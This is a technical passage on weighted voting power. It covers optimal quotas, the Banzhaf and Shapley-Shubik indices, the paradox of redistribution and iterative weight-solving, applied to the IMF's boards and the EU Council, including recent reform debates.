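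The formula can be checked exactly for a body with one two-vote member and 24 one-vote members. It sets the quota at 60.2% of the 26 votes, so a proposal needs 16. At that quota, the two-vote member is critical in 3,268,760 coalitions and each of the others in 1,634,380, so it has exactly twice the power of each. That ratio is 2.08 when a proposal needs 14 votes and 1.28 when it needs 23.

Two papers print the formula incorrectly. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* leaves out the squares. Since the weights add up to 1, that version would require unanimity in every body. Boratyn and colleagues raise the sum of squares to the power −1 instead of ½, which gives a quota above 100% for any body with more than one voting member.

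A simpler rule needs only the number of members, $M$. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, assume square-root weights and treat every division of the population among the members as equally likely. If $x_i$ is a member's share of the population, $\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$ equals $1/\sum\sqrt{x_i}$, and the average of $\sqrt{x_i}$ is close to $\sqrt{\pi}/(2\sqrt{M})$. Hence

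$$q \approx \frac12+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi M}}.$$

For 27 members this is 60.9%. The formula with the actual weights gives 61.6%, and the exact optimum is 61.5%.

Matching power to weight in this way makes decisions harder to reach. If the total vote is roughly normally distributed, about 15.9% of coalitions win at $q^*$, however many members there are, compared with about half at a simple majority. Each member's absolute Banzhaf measure falls to about 61% of its value at a 50% quota.

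### Checking the quota against exact shares

The formula is a starting point. The table of coalition counts gives exact Banzhaf shares for all quotas at once, so the designer can compare the shares with the weights at several quotas on either side of $q^*$ with little extra computation. To do this, the designer needs to choose one of several measures of the gap between two lists of percentages.

- The *Euclidean distance*, $\sqrt{\sum(\beta_i-w_i)^2}$, depends mostly on the members with the largest gaps in percentage points, who are usually the heaviest.
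- The *sum of absolute differences*, $\sum|\beta_i-w_i|$, gives every percentage point the same importance.
- The *largest ratio* is the greatest value of $\beta_i/w_i$ or $w_i/\beta_i$ for any member. It protects small members, for whom a tiny gap in points can mean half or double the intended power.
- *Pearson's correlation* measures how closely the shares follow a straight line when plotted against the weights.

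Suppose three members have weights of 50%, 40% and 10% and power shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The second and third members' gaps count equally in the two distances, since each is ten points. The largest ratio of power to weight is 2, for the third member, while the second member has three quarters of its intended power.

A more serious weakness of correlation is that it ignores any compression towards equality that leaves the points on a straight line, and a high quota compresses power in much the same way. If the weights are 50%, 30% and 20% and the power shares are 41.7%, 31.7% and 26.7%, the correlation is perfect, although the gaps between members are only half as large in power as in weight. Correlation is best used alongside a measure of the distance between power shares and weights.

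The Council of 1958 shows why the formula's quota needs an exact check. The formula gives 72.2%, or 13 of the 17 votes. At that quota Luxembourg has 11.1% of the Banzhaf power and 5.9% of the votes, so the largest ratio between power and weight is 1.89. At a quota of 12 votes Luxembourg is a dummy with no power, and the largest ratio is infinite. A simple majority of 9 votes is the best quota by both distances and by the largest ratio, which is 1.70. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which works poorly in a body with so few possible vote totals.

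### The IMF's best quota

The formula gives a quota of 60.9% for the current weights of the IMF's Board of Governors. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* compares exact Banzhaf shares with the weights at each quota from 50% to 87%. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar (2019) made the same comparison for the 24 members of the Executive Board in *Correlation and Inequality in Weighted Majority Voting Games*, using correlation and two standard measures of inequality, the Gini index and the coefficient of variation. By the inequality measures, the best quota is the one that makes power as unequally distributed as the votes.

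| Method | Best quota, Board of Governors | Best quota, Executive Board |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 58% | – |
| Sum of absolute differences | 59% | – |
| Largest ratio | 58% | – |
| Correlation | 58% | 60% |
| Gini index | – | 61% |
| Coefficient of variation | – | 60% |
| Formula for $q^*$ | 60.9% | 62.4% |

At a 58% quota, Japan has the largest ratio of power to weight on the Board of Governors, 1.027, and the American ratio is almost the same. No country's power differs from its weight by more than 3% of that weight. On the Executive Board, the American director has 16.5% of the votes and, at a 60% quota, 16.6% of the Banzhaf power.

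The correlation between power and weight understates how much the choice of quota matters. On the Executive Board it is 0.994 at a 50% quota, even though the American director has far more power than weight at that quota, and 0.961 at 70%. It falls substantially only at 85%, to 0.763. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar conclude that the IMF's existing quotas of 50%, 70% and 85% are all worse than 60%. The evidence supports them if the aim is to match power to weight, but a designer should judge how much worse each quota is from the power shares, not the correlation.

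With a quota of 58%, 26.2% of the coalitions in the Board of Governors win, and with a quota of 59%, 23.3% do. Raising the quota for ordinary decisions from a simple majority to 58% would therefore roughly halve the power to act. Lowering the quota for major decisions from 85% to 58% would make them much easier to pass but would end the American veto. A government that values its veto is unlikely to give it up in exchange for power proportional to its weight.

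### Correcting for a dominant member

The formula's quota of 60.9% is two to three percentage points too high for the Board of Governors. At that quota, the dominant-member approximation gives the United States about 14% of the power, below its 16.49% of the votes. Słomczyński and Życzkowski state that their formula requires the largest weight to be much smaller than $\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, but in the IMF the American weight is 76% of that value.

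The same approximation gives a better estimate. It treats the United States' power per vote as the average height of the others' normal curve over a window as wide as the American weight, and a small member's as the average of the curve's heights at the two ends of that window. Power matches weight at the quota where these two averages are equal.

For a narrow window, they are equal one standard deviation above the centre of the curve. For a wider one, a series expansion gives

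$$q \approx \frac12+\sigma'+\frac{w^2}{40\,\sigma'},$$

where $w$ is the dominant member's weight and $\sigma'$ is the standard deviation of the others' combined yes vote. Expanding the original formula gives the same expression with 8 in place of 40, so it overstates how far a dominant member's weight should raise the quota.

For the Board of Governors, $\sigma'$ is 7.1 points and the corrected estimate is 58.1%. For the Executive Board, they are 9.2 points and 60.0%. Both estimates agree with the exact calculations. A designer should still check the exact shares, because the correction is a rough extension of the normal approximation, not an established theorem, and both bodies have the same dominant member.

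The choice of quota matters much less when no member is dominant. In an EU of 27 with square-root weights, Germany would have 9.55% of the votes. The correction formula for shares gives it about 9.9% of the power at a 50% quota and about 8.5% at 74%, a drop of about 1.4 points. In the IMF, the United States loses more than that when the quota rises from 58% to 60%.

### The European Union since Nice

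The EU's governments have changed both the weights and the quotas of the Council twice since 2000. The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, required a winning coalition to have a majority of the member states, 62% of the population, and about 73.9% of the negotiated voting weights. Życzkowski and Słomczyński report that the third condition mattered most, because a coalition that met it almost always met the other two. Negotiators had set the weights ad hoc, and some countries, including Germany and Romania, had much less power than square-root weights would have given them.

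The Treaty of Lisbon, whose voting rule took effect in November 2014, abolished the negotiated weights. A proposal now needs support from 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking group must contain at least four states. Governments had agreed on almost the same rule in 2004 for a European constitution that never came into force.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński proposed their alternative in *Voting in the European Union* (2004), while governments were still negotiating the constitution. Each state's weight would be proportional to the square root of its population, and the quota would be 62%. Journalists called the plan the *Jagiellonian compromise*, after the pair's university in Kraków.

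The square root comes from Penrose. If a country's $N$ citizens vote by coin toss, the chance that one of them decides the national result is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$. In a country with four times as many people, each citizen has half the chance, so the country needs twice the power in the Council to compensate. The argument assumes that citizens vote independently. If everyone in a country voted the same way, the right weight would be the population itself.

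The table compares the constitution's rule with the compromise in an EU of 27 members, which included the United Kingdom but not Croatia. The figures come from the 2006 paper and are based on 2003 populations.

| Member | Population, millions | Banzhaf share, constitution's rule, % | Square-root weight, % | Banzhaf share, 61.4% quota, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 82.5 | 11.87 | 9.55 | 9.54 |
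| France | 59.6 | 8.74 | 8.11 | 8.12 |
| Spain | 41.6 | 6.37 | 6.78 | 6.79 |
| Poland | 38.2 | 5.89 | 6.49 | 6.50 |
| Romania | 21.8 | 4.22 | 4.91 | 4.91 |
| Greece | 11.0 | 2.88 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Ireland | 4.0 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Latvia | 2.3 | 1.82 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Malta | 0.4 | 1.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Under the compromise, every state's Banzhaf share is within 0.01 points of its weight. The constitution's rule favours the four largest states through its population condition and the smallest states through its condition on the number of states, while the countries from Spain down to Ireland lose. The compromise would have given the largest states more power than under Nice and less than under Lisbon.

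### Two thresholds at once

The formula for $q^*$ does not apply to the Lisbon rule because that rule is not a single weighted vote. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) describes it as a combination of three votes. A coalition wins if it has at least 65% of the population and 15 states, or at least 24 states whatever their population. The 24-state condition makes almost no difference, since only about 20 of 134 million coalitions depend on it.

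Leaving out the condition on the number of states gives a misleading result. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar applied their method to the population condition alone, for the 28 EU members before Brexit. They found that a 66% quota was best by correlation and both inequality measures, and concluded that the actual 65% is close to optimal. The formula for $q^*$ gives a similar 65.3% for their weights. Petróczy and Csató object that this ignores the condition on the number of states, and their own figures support the objection. On the Shapley-Shubik index, Malta has 0.83% of the power with 0.12% of the population, and Poland has 6.84% with 8.41%. A population vote on its own would leave Malta's share of power close to its share of the population.

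When a voting rule has two conditions, a designer has to search pairs of thresholds. Petróczy and Csató calculated Shapley-Shubik shares for every population threshold from 51% to 80%, combined with every requirement from 11 to 20 states. Lowering both thresholds changes the shares little, because a lower population threshold tends to help small states and a lower state requirement tends to help large ones. The table gives four of the pairs, and the last column shows the largest proportion of its present power that any country would lose.

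| Population threshold | States needed, of 27 | Coalitions that win | Largest loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (current) | 15 | 13.2% | – |
| 61% | 14 | 20.8% | 1.98% (Spain) |
| 57% | 13 | 30.1% | 3.20% (Germany) |
| 72% | 17 | 4.2% | 3.19% (Austria) |

The Council could therefore more than double its power to act while leaving every country's Shapley-Shubik share within 5.5% of its present value. Unlike the search for $q^*$, this approach keeps the existing distribution of power, fair or not, and looks for a rule that makes decisions easier.

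In September 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed a different change, requiring 60% of the states and 60% of the population. This would raise the requirement on states to 17 of 27, after rounding up, and lower the one on population. Petróczy and Csató calculated the effects, which the working group had not done. They find that the share of winning coalitions would fall to 8.4% and that inequality in power between states, measured by the Gini index, would fall by more than 43%.

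*EU Roadmap for a Larger Union* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed on 6 October 2026 to replace unanimity in the Council with qualified majority voting on sanctions, some foreign policy and measures against tax fraud. Admitting a new member would still need unanimity. *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission found the EU can grow within the existing treaties, which set the 55% and 65% thresholds.

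Moving the decisions concerned from unanimity to qualified majority would change their quota far more than any of the threshold adjustments. Under unanimity, each of the 27 states has 3.7% of the power on either index. Under the present qualified majority, Germany's Shapley-Shubik share is 17.87% and Malta's is 0.83%. But only one coalition in 134 million can pass a proposal under unanimity, so Malta would be giving up a large share of a very small power to act.

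### When members join or weights change

The best quota changes with the weights. Under the square-root system, it fell from 64.4% for an EU of 15 members to 62.0% for 25 and 61.5% for 27. The simple rule based on the number of members gives 59.8% for an EU of 33 and 59.4% for one of 36. Słomczyński and Życzkowski therefore advised governments against writing a fixed percentage into the European constitution. A treaty could contain the formula instead, so that the quota would adjust without an amendment.

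In a body with no dominant member, keeping the same quota as membership grows makes little difference to how closely power matches weight. If a square-root Council kept its 61.6% quota after growing to 36 members, Germany's Banzhaf share would be about 1% smaller than its weight, a gap of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Power shifts less predictably under the Lisbon thresholds. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, calculated both indices for two enlargements under the present rule. If the six Western Balkan countries joined, the largest states would lose power and the smallest would gain, even though every current member's share of the population would fall. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well, every current member would lose power, and Ukraine would have the fifth-largest share.

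Rounding probably explains part of the difference. In an EU of 33 states, the 55% requirement rounds up to 19 states, or 57.6%. In an EU of 36, it rounds up to 20, or 55.6%, the same proportion as today. Enlargement to 33 therefore makes the condition on states stricter in practice, and that condition favours small countries.

In the IMF, a change in the weights would matter more. In February 2016, when the American weight rose temporarily to 23.26%, a 58% quota would have given the United States about 26% of the Banzhaf power, by the dominant-member approximation. This is nearly three points above its weight, whereas a few months earlier the same quota would have matched its power closely to its weight. If the IMF adopted a quota to keep power close to weight, it would need to recalculate that quota with every revision of subscriptions, preferably before the new votes took effect.

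## Changing the weights without perverse results

When members reopen the weights, they bargain over vote shares, but the effect of a change in votes on power depends on the quota. Suppose that the United States, with 16.49% of the IMF's votes, gave up one percentage point and every other member's votes grew in proportion. The table gives the American shares before and after this change, and its third row shows a cut to just below 15% of the votes. The Banzhaf figures come from the dominant-member approximation and the Shapley-Shubik figures from the formulas for one large member.

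| US votes, % | Banzhaf share at 50%, % | Shapley-Shubik share at 50%, % | Banzhaf share at 85%, % | Shapley-Shubik share at 85%, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.49 | 23.9 | 19.7 | 4.10 | 18.0 |
| 15.50 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 4.08 | 17.8 |
| 14.90 | 20.1 | 17.5 | 4.06 | 17.5 |

At a simple majority, losing one point of votes lowers the United States' Banzhaf share by about 2.4 points and its Shapley-Shubik share by 1.4 points. At an 85% quota, the approximation overstates its Banzhaf share, but the change really is tiny, because the share of a member with a veto depends only on the average size of the winning coalitions. When the United States has 16.49% of the votes, a winning coalition can leave out at most 18.0% of the other members' votes. After the cut it can leave out at most 17.8%, so winning coalitions stay almost the same size.

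China shows the same contrast. Its share of the votes rose from 2.22% in 1999 to 6.08% today. Its Banzhaf share at a simple majority rose almost as much, from 2.0% to 5.5%. At an 85% quota, its Banzhaf share rose only from 2.7% to 2.9%, because China was already critical in most winning coalitions and could gain little more.

A cut below 15% would end the formal American veto, meaning the power to block a proposal alone, yet neither index changes abruptly at that point. With the United States at 14.9%, the other members would hold 85.1% of the votes and could outvote it only if practically all of them agreed. If Luxembourg, with about 0.3% of the votes, joined the United States in voting no, the proposal would fail.

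### Losing weight and gaining power

A member can lose votes in a reform and come out with more power. Suppose three members have 55, 35 and 10 votes and the quota is 51. The first member decides everything, and the second has no power. If a reform changes the weights to 49, 34 and 17, any two members can pass a proposal, so each has a third of the power on either index. The second member has lost a vote but gained a third of the power, because the first member can no longer pass a proposal alone.

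The economists Dietrich Fischer and Andrew Schotter named this the *paradox of redistribution*. In an example from their 1978 paper, *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution"*, a coalition needs more than 70% of the votes to win. With weights of 55%, 35% and 10%, the two larger members need each other and share the power equally. With weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, the largest member no longer needs one particular partner and can win with either of the others, so its Banzhaf share rises from 50% to 60% although it has lost five percentage points of the votes.

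In a related paradox, a member can gain power when new members join. When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the European Community in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from one in 17 to two in 58. But it stopped being a dummy, because the new quota was 41 and Luxembourg was now critical whenever the rest of a coalition had 39 or 40 votes. For example, Belgium, the Netherlands and three of the four largest states together had 40.

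Fischer and Schotter asked whether some distributions of weight are safe, meaning that no redistribution at the same quota can reduce a member's weight but increase its power. Some three-member distributions are safe, such as weights of 55%, 23% and 22% at a quota of 70%. No distribution is safe on the Banzhaf index with six or more members, or on the Shapley-Shubik index with seven or more.

The proof uses a body of eight with a 70% quota, in which one member has only 1% of the votes, a second has 69.25%, a third has 29.25%, and the other five divide the remaining 0.5%. A coalition wins exactly when it includes the second member and at least one of the first and third, so the other five never make a difference. The member with 1% has a Banzhaf share of one fifth and a Shapley-Shubik share of one sixth, and the same construction works for any weight, however small. In any body of six, the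 lightest member has at most one sixth of the Banzhaf power, so redistributing the weights can always reduce that member's weight and raise its share to a fifth. For the Shapley-Shubik index the same step needs seven members, since one seventh is less than one sixth. At a simple majority the construction gives the small member a third of the power, and four members are then enough for either index.

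These redistributions are extreme, since they give nearly all the votes to two members. The theorem doesn't cover modest reforms, and Fischer and Schotter ran simulations to see how common the paradox is. They drew pairs of weight distributions at random, one for before the reform and one for after, with every division of the votes equally likely. With three members and a simple majority, 617 of 10,000 pairs produced a paradox, close to the theoretical probability of one in sixteen. With six members, about 30% did. The frequency rose with the number of members, at least for small bodies. As the quota rose from one half, the frequency fell until the quota was near 70%, then rose again, a pattern they could not explain.

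The 30 per cent figure is a poor guide to an actual reform, because the simulated weights before and after were unrelated. It is also the chance that at least one of the six members loses weight but gains power, so the chance for any given member is lower. The reverse paradox, in which a member gains weight but loses power, is exactly as frequent in such a simulation, since swapping "before" and "after" turns one paradox into the other. It cannot happen in a body where every member has a veto.

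A change in weights can produce a paradox under one index but not the other. In one of Fischer and Schotter's examples, with four members and a 60% quota, a member's weight falls from 20.2% to 18.7%. Its Banzhaf share rises from one sixth to one fifth, while its Shapley-Shubik share stays at one sixth.

### Thirty-eight countries in the IMF

The best-known real case comes from a 1980 paper on the IMF by Jacob Dreyer and Schotter. Fischer and Schotter report that an amendment reduced the weights of 38 countries, all of which gained Banzhaf power. The quota in the comparison also rose, from 80% to 85%. Fischer and Schotter say the paradox could have occurred without this increase. That is true in principle, but it does not show that the new weights caused the paradox here.

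The quota probably explains a large part of the result. By Leech's figures, raising it from 80% to 85% with the 1999 weights held fixed moves about 5.2 percentage points of Banzhaf share from the five largest members to everyone else. A small country could therefore lose some votes and still end up with a larger share. The absolute measure is less favorable for all 38 countries that gained share, because the total power being shared almost vanished. At 1999 weights, the probability that a random vote passes is about one in 2,000 with an 80% quota and one in 80,000 with an 85% quota.

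In a body as large as the IMF, cutting the dominant member's weight can produce a perverse result smoothly, without a jump in which sums of weights reach the quota. At a simple majority, reducing the United States from 16.49% to 15.5% of the votes raises each other member's Banzhaf power per vote by about 2%. A country could therefore lose up to 2% of its own votes in the same reform (going from 1.00% of the total to 0.98%, say) without losing any power share.

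A reformer can catch such results only by calculating power before and after, at each quota that the body uses.

### Solving for the weights

The remedy is to turn the problem round. The members first agree on the power that each should have, and then find weights that produce it. Leech proposed a simple procedure. Let $d$ be the list of target shares and $\beta(w)$ the list of Banzhaf shares that weights $w$ produce at the chosen quota. Start with any reasonable weights, such as the targets themselves, and repeat

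$$w^{\text{new}} = w + \lambda\,\bigl(d - \beta(w)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the size of the steps. A member with too much power loses weight, and a member with too little gains some. Since the targets and the shares both add up to 100%, the weights keep adding up to 100% too. If the weights stop changing, $\beta(w)$ equals $d$ and the problem is solved. Leech stopped when the squared gaps between power and target added up to less than $10^{-15}$.

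Applied to the IMF's 178 members in 1999, with each member's existing vote share as its target, the procedure converged at both quotas.

| Member | Target power, % | Weight needed at a 50% quota, % | Weight needed at an 85% quota, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.55 | 14.06 | 69.78 |
| Japan | 6.30 | 6.53 | 2.20 |
| Germany | 6.15 | 6.38 | 2.16 |
| France | 5.08 | 5.27 | 1.82 |
| China | 2.22 | 2.32 | 0.82 |
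| Mexico | 1.23 | 1.29 | 0.46 |

The United States would need 69.78% of the votes to have 17.55% of the power at an 85% quota. The other members would then hold 30.22%, and a proposal would need 15.22% from them, just over half their votes, as well as American consent. The United States would therefore have a veto over a body that otherwise decided by simple majority, and it would be decisive in about half of all divisions.

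One set of weights cannot produce the intended power shares at both quotas. With 69.78% of the votes, the United States would decide every simple-majority question alone, and with 14.06% it would have no veto at 85%. The corresponding figures for the Executive Board are similar, at 67.45% and 14.9%. A body that wants its power shares to hold for two classes of decision can give each class its own weights or use a single quota. Leech recommends using a simple majority for every decision, with weights calculated for that quota.

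### Step size and failure to converge

Leech says only that the procedure works if it converges, with "some appropriate" $\lambda$. A poor choice of $\lambda$ is the easiest way for it to fail. In 1999 the American Banzhaf share at a simple majority was 25.40%, against a target of 17.55%. With $\lambda = 1$, the first step cuts the American weight by 7.85 points, to 9.7%, far below the solution. Under the dominant-member approximation, the next steps give 16.4%, 10.9% and 15.9%, and the oscillations shrink very slowly. With $\lambda = \tfrac12$, the first step gives 13.6% and the second 13.8%, where the approximation settles, 0.2 points from Leech's exact result.

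If a member gains $s$ points of power for each point of weight, every round multiplies its remaining error by roughly $1-\lambda s$. The error therefore shrinks only if $\lambda$ is below $2/s$, and $1/s$ is about the best choice. For the United States, $s$ is about 2 near the solution, so $\lambda = 1$ makes the factor about −1, and the error changes sign without shrinking much. In a body with one dominant member and many small, similar ones, $s$ can be much larger, and the steps must be smaller. If the gaps grow or alternate in sign from round to round, halving $\lambda$ is the first thing to try.

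If no weights can produce the target shares, the procedure can't reach them with any step size. In a body of three with a quota above half, only four lists of Banzhaf shares are possible (apart from the order of the members): 100, 0, 0; 50, 50, 0; 60, 20, 20; and a third each. Suppose the members want shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and set the quota at 51 of 100 votes. Starting from weights of 50, 30 and 20 with $\lambda = \tfrac12$, the procedure finds shares of 60, 20 and 20 and moves to weights of 45, 35 and 20. These give a third each, so it moves to 53.3, 33.3 and 13.3, which makes the first member a dictator. The next weights are 28.3, 48.3 and 23.3, and the weights never settle. The nearest attainable shares are 60, 20 and 20, which miss the target by 20 points in total.

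For small bodies, listing every possible voting rule is better than iterating. Four members with a quota above half can have only 14 essentially different rules, which produce 12 distinct sets of Banzhaf shares. A designer who wants shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent can compare that target with all 12. The closest is 41.7, 25, 25 and 8.3 percent, which differs from the target by a total of 13.3 percentage points. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 with a quota of 6 already produce it, so the designer knows before negotiations start that no other weights will do better.

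The number of distinct rules grows from 14 with four members to 62 with five, 566 with six and about 495 million with nine, so listing them all becomes impractical. An integer program can take the search somewhat further. It uses a yes-or-no variable for each coalition to record whether that coalition wins, and its constraints ensure that some set of weights produces the pattern. A body of ten needs 1,024 such variables. In bodies of more than ten, the attainable shares usually lie close enough together for the iteration to work, provided the designer keeps the best weights found so far, rounds them to whole votes and recalculates the shares. Large gaps between attainable shares can remain even in a large body if the quota is near unanimity or the target needs very uneven weights.

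### What earlier IMF reforms did to power

The IMF has never set its weights by their effect on power. At a 2006 meeting in Singapore, the governors raised the subscriptions of China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey, which were among the most underrepresented members, and agreed to at least double the basic votes. Leech and Leech (2009), in *Reforming IMF and World Bank governance*, examined these changes with power indices and found that basic votes had a weak effect. They tested the effect of raising the basic votes from about 2% of all votes to 11%, their share when the IMF began, and to 25%. In both cases the United States kept a larger share of the power than of the votes.

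Basic votes reduce the dominant member's weight, but they also make the other members' weights more alike, which helps a dominant member. On 2008 subscriptions, basic votes worth 25% of the total would cut the American weight from 16.8% to about 13%, while the standard deviation of the other members' combined vote would fall from about 7.2 points to 5.9. By the dominant-member approximation, the American Banzhaf share would still be about 18%. The reform would therefore reduce American power roughly in proportion to American votes, leaving the excess of power over weight almost unchanged.

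At an 85% quota there was even less to reform, because the largest members already had nearly equal power. Leech and Leech found that in 2008 only eight countries had a smaller share of the power than of the weight at that quota, while the smallest members' power share was about 1.6 times their weight share.

In *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF*, Leech and Leech (2012) compare voting power in 2006 and 2012, before and after reforms that supporters had called radical, and call the effects "disappointingly small". Their comparison ends before the larger increase that took effect in 2016, and their description fits the United States better than China. The United States' vote share has fallen by 1.3 percentage points since 1996, and its Banzhaf share at a simple majority has fallen by 3.7 points. China's Banzhaf share at that quota has grown by more than two and a half times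 since 1999.

The same paper finds that the groups of countries that elect most of the Executive Board's directors give disproportionate power to Belgium and the Netherlands and leave many members effectively without a vote. According to Leech, Italy, Canada, Brazil, India, Argentina and Switzerland each held more than half the votes in their groups in 1999. If such a group decides its position by majority, its other members are dummies on the Board. Giving them more votes increases their director's voting weight but not their own power, unless the increase ends the largest member's majority within the group. A reform meant to help a poor country can therefore add to the power of a richer one.

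Leech and Leech's 2009 paper also tests weights proportional to the square root of each member's subscription. At a simple majority, power matches weight closely for every member, with a visible difference only for the United States, and no iteration is needed. Weights proportional to the square root of population do nearly as well, giving China 5.48% of the power with 5.11% of the votes. Both rules work because they flatten the weights until no member dominates. Penrose's argument about citizens' equal influence supports the population rule, but Leech and Leech concede that the subscription rule is hard to justify as democratic. Many governments would resist either rule as a break in the link between money paid and votes received.

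### The sixteenth and seventeenth reviews

The IMF reviews subscriptions, which it calls quotas, at least every five years. The sixteenth review, which ended in December 2023, proposed a 50% increase for every member. Because basic votes are a fixed percentage of the total, an equal percentage increase leaves vote shares unchanged once all members have paid, so no member's power changes at any voting threshold. Power can change while some members have yet to pay, as it did during the staggered payments of early 2016.

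Members with 85% of all subscriptions must consent to the increase, and the United States can block it alone. According to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), which monitors the IMF and the World Bank, the United States had not ratified it by April 2026. That month the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve it during the year, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). In May the IMF moved the deadline for consent, originally November 2024, to 15 November 2026, in its *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). In October the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the IMF had sufficient resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

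The seventeenth review covers changes in vote shares. The Executive Board missed its June 2025 deadline for producing options and in April 2026 produced general principles instead, the IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles* (2026). Under these principles, changes should make shares better reflect members' positions in the world economy, protect the poorest members and avoid "excessive change" for any one member in a single review. The document also records an agreement to develop a new formula to replace the one from 2008. *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026), in The Rio Times, reports that by October the IMF was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members.

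The principles concern shares of subscriptions, not power, and the two can move in opposite directions. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, calculated that if the IMF applied the 2008 formula in full to all subscriptions, the United States would fall to 13.99% of the votes and China would rise to 13.84%. They regard this as politically impossible, but it marks the far end of the range. The table adds estimates of power at a simple majority. The Banzhaf shares after the change come from Leech's approximation with both large members treated exactly, assuming the other 189 members keep their present relative weights. All the Shapley-Shubik shares come from the formula for two large members.

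| | Votes, now and after, % | Banzhaf share, now and after, % | Shapley-Shubik share, now and after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49, 13.99 | 23.3, 14.0 | 19.6, 15.7 |
| China | 6.08, 13.84 | 5.5, 13.7 | 6.2, 15.5 |
| Other 189 members | 77.43, 72.17 | 71.3, 72.3 | 74.2, 68.9 |

The United States would lose 2.5 points of votes and about nine points of Banzhaf share. About five of those nine points would come from its own lost votes. If it fell to 13.99% and the other members' votes all scaled up in proportion, its Banzhaf share would be about 18%. It would lose the other four points because China would have as many votes and would often cancel the American vote.

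In the last row, the other 189 members would together lose more than five percentage points of the votes but gain about one point of Banzhaf share, which is a paradox of redistribution. Colodenco and colleagues find that lower-income countries would lose subscription shares under the formula, and they count this against it. On the Banzhaf index at a simple majority, each vote outside the two largest members would carry about 9% more power, so a poor country could lose up to 8% of its votes without losing Banzhaf share. On the Shapley-Shubik index, it would lose power almost in proportion to its votes.

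At an 85% quota, the Banzhaf shares of the United States and China would probably both stay near 3%. The United States would lose its veto but could still block a decision with any member or group holding slightly more than 1% of the votes. China would need slightly less than 1.2%.

Colodenco and colleagues consider a reform feasible only if it preserves the American veto and does not give China one. Under these conditions, the United States can give up at most 1.5 points of its vote share. If the other members' votes grew in proportion, a cut of that size would lower the American Banzhaf share by about 3.5 points at a simple majority and by almost nothing at 85%. Negotiators who want to avoid excessive change would therefore have to specify the quota at which they are measuring it.

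## Deciding which measure to judge a reform by

Raising the IMF's quota from 50% to 85% cuts the United States' share of power by about seven eighths on the Banzhaf index but by less than a tenth on the Shapley-Shubik index. A government weighing such a reform needs to know how much of the Banzhaf loss would show up in real decisions and how much comes from the way the index is built. The two features of the index that matter most are that it gives shares of power instead of amounts and that it treats members as if they voted by tossing coins.

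### Shares hide levels

Leech uses the Banzhaf index throughout the main paper on the IMF, but warns there that Banzhaf shares cannot be compared across quotas, because the total being shared also changes. For example, each of $n$ members has a share of $1/n$ whether a proposal needs every member's vote or only one, even though almost nothing passes under the first rule and almost everything passes under the second.

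Japan is a less extreme case. On the 1999 weights, its Banzhaf share peaks near a 65% quota, but its chance of deciding the outcome is 12.3% at that quota, compared with 16.7% at a simple majority. Its share rises only because the United States' chance falls much faster.

The same confusion arose in a dispute about the EU. The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, asked why four Mediterranean governments would ever vote as a bloc in a Council of 15, since their combined Banzhaf share would fall from 32% to 25%. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, replied that governments should care about the influence they would have, not about their share of everyone's influence. The bloc would decide the outcome with probability 35.5%, while the four governments' separate probabilities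 add up to only 32.5%. (Even that sum overstates what they have apart, because two of them can be critical in the same vote.)

Coleman's three measures avoid the problem because none of them is a share. The table gives Leech's figures for the IMF's Board of Governors on the 1999 weights.

| Quota, % | Power to act, % | US power to prevent, % | US power to initiate, % | Japan's power to prevent, % | Japan's power to initiate, % |
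|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 60 | 21.9 | 98.3 | 27.6 | 41.1 | 11.6 |
| 70 | 3.2 | 99.99 | 3.3 | 79.4 | 2.6 |
| 85 | 0.0012 | 100 | 0.0012 | 99.8 | 0.0012 |

At a 70% quota, the United States can already block almost any proposal, so raising the quota to 85% adds almost nothing to its power to prevent action. Japan's power to prevent action rises from 79.4% to 99.8%. At 85%, neither country can do much to get a proposal passed.

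A member's absolute Banzhaf measure is twice the product of its power to prevent action and the body's power to act. At an 85% quota, the power to prevent action is close to 1 for both the United States and Japan, so their Banzhaf shares are equal. Calling this a transfer of power from the United States to Japan would be misleading, because Japan gains the ability to block and both countries lose nearly all their ability to initiate action.

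### Coin tosses and real votes

Coleman's measures count every coalition equally, so they also assume that members vote by coin toss. Under that assumption, the IMF would pass about one proposal in 80,000 at an 85% quota. Yet it has repeatedly raised its members' subscriptions, which takes 85% of the votes each time. Governments negotiate until a proposal has enough support and seldom bring forward one that has no chance.

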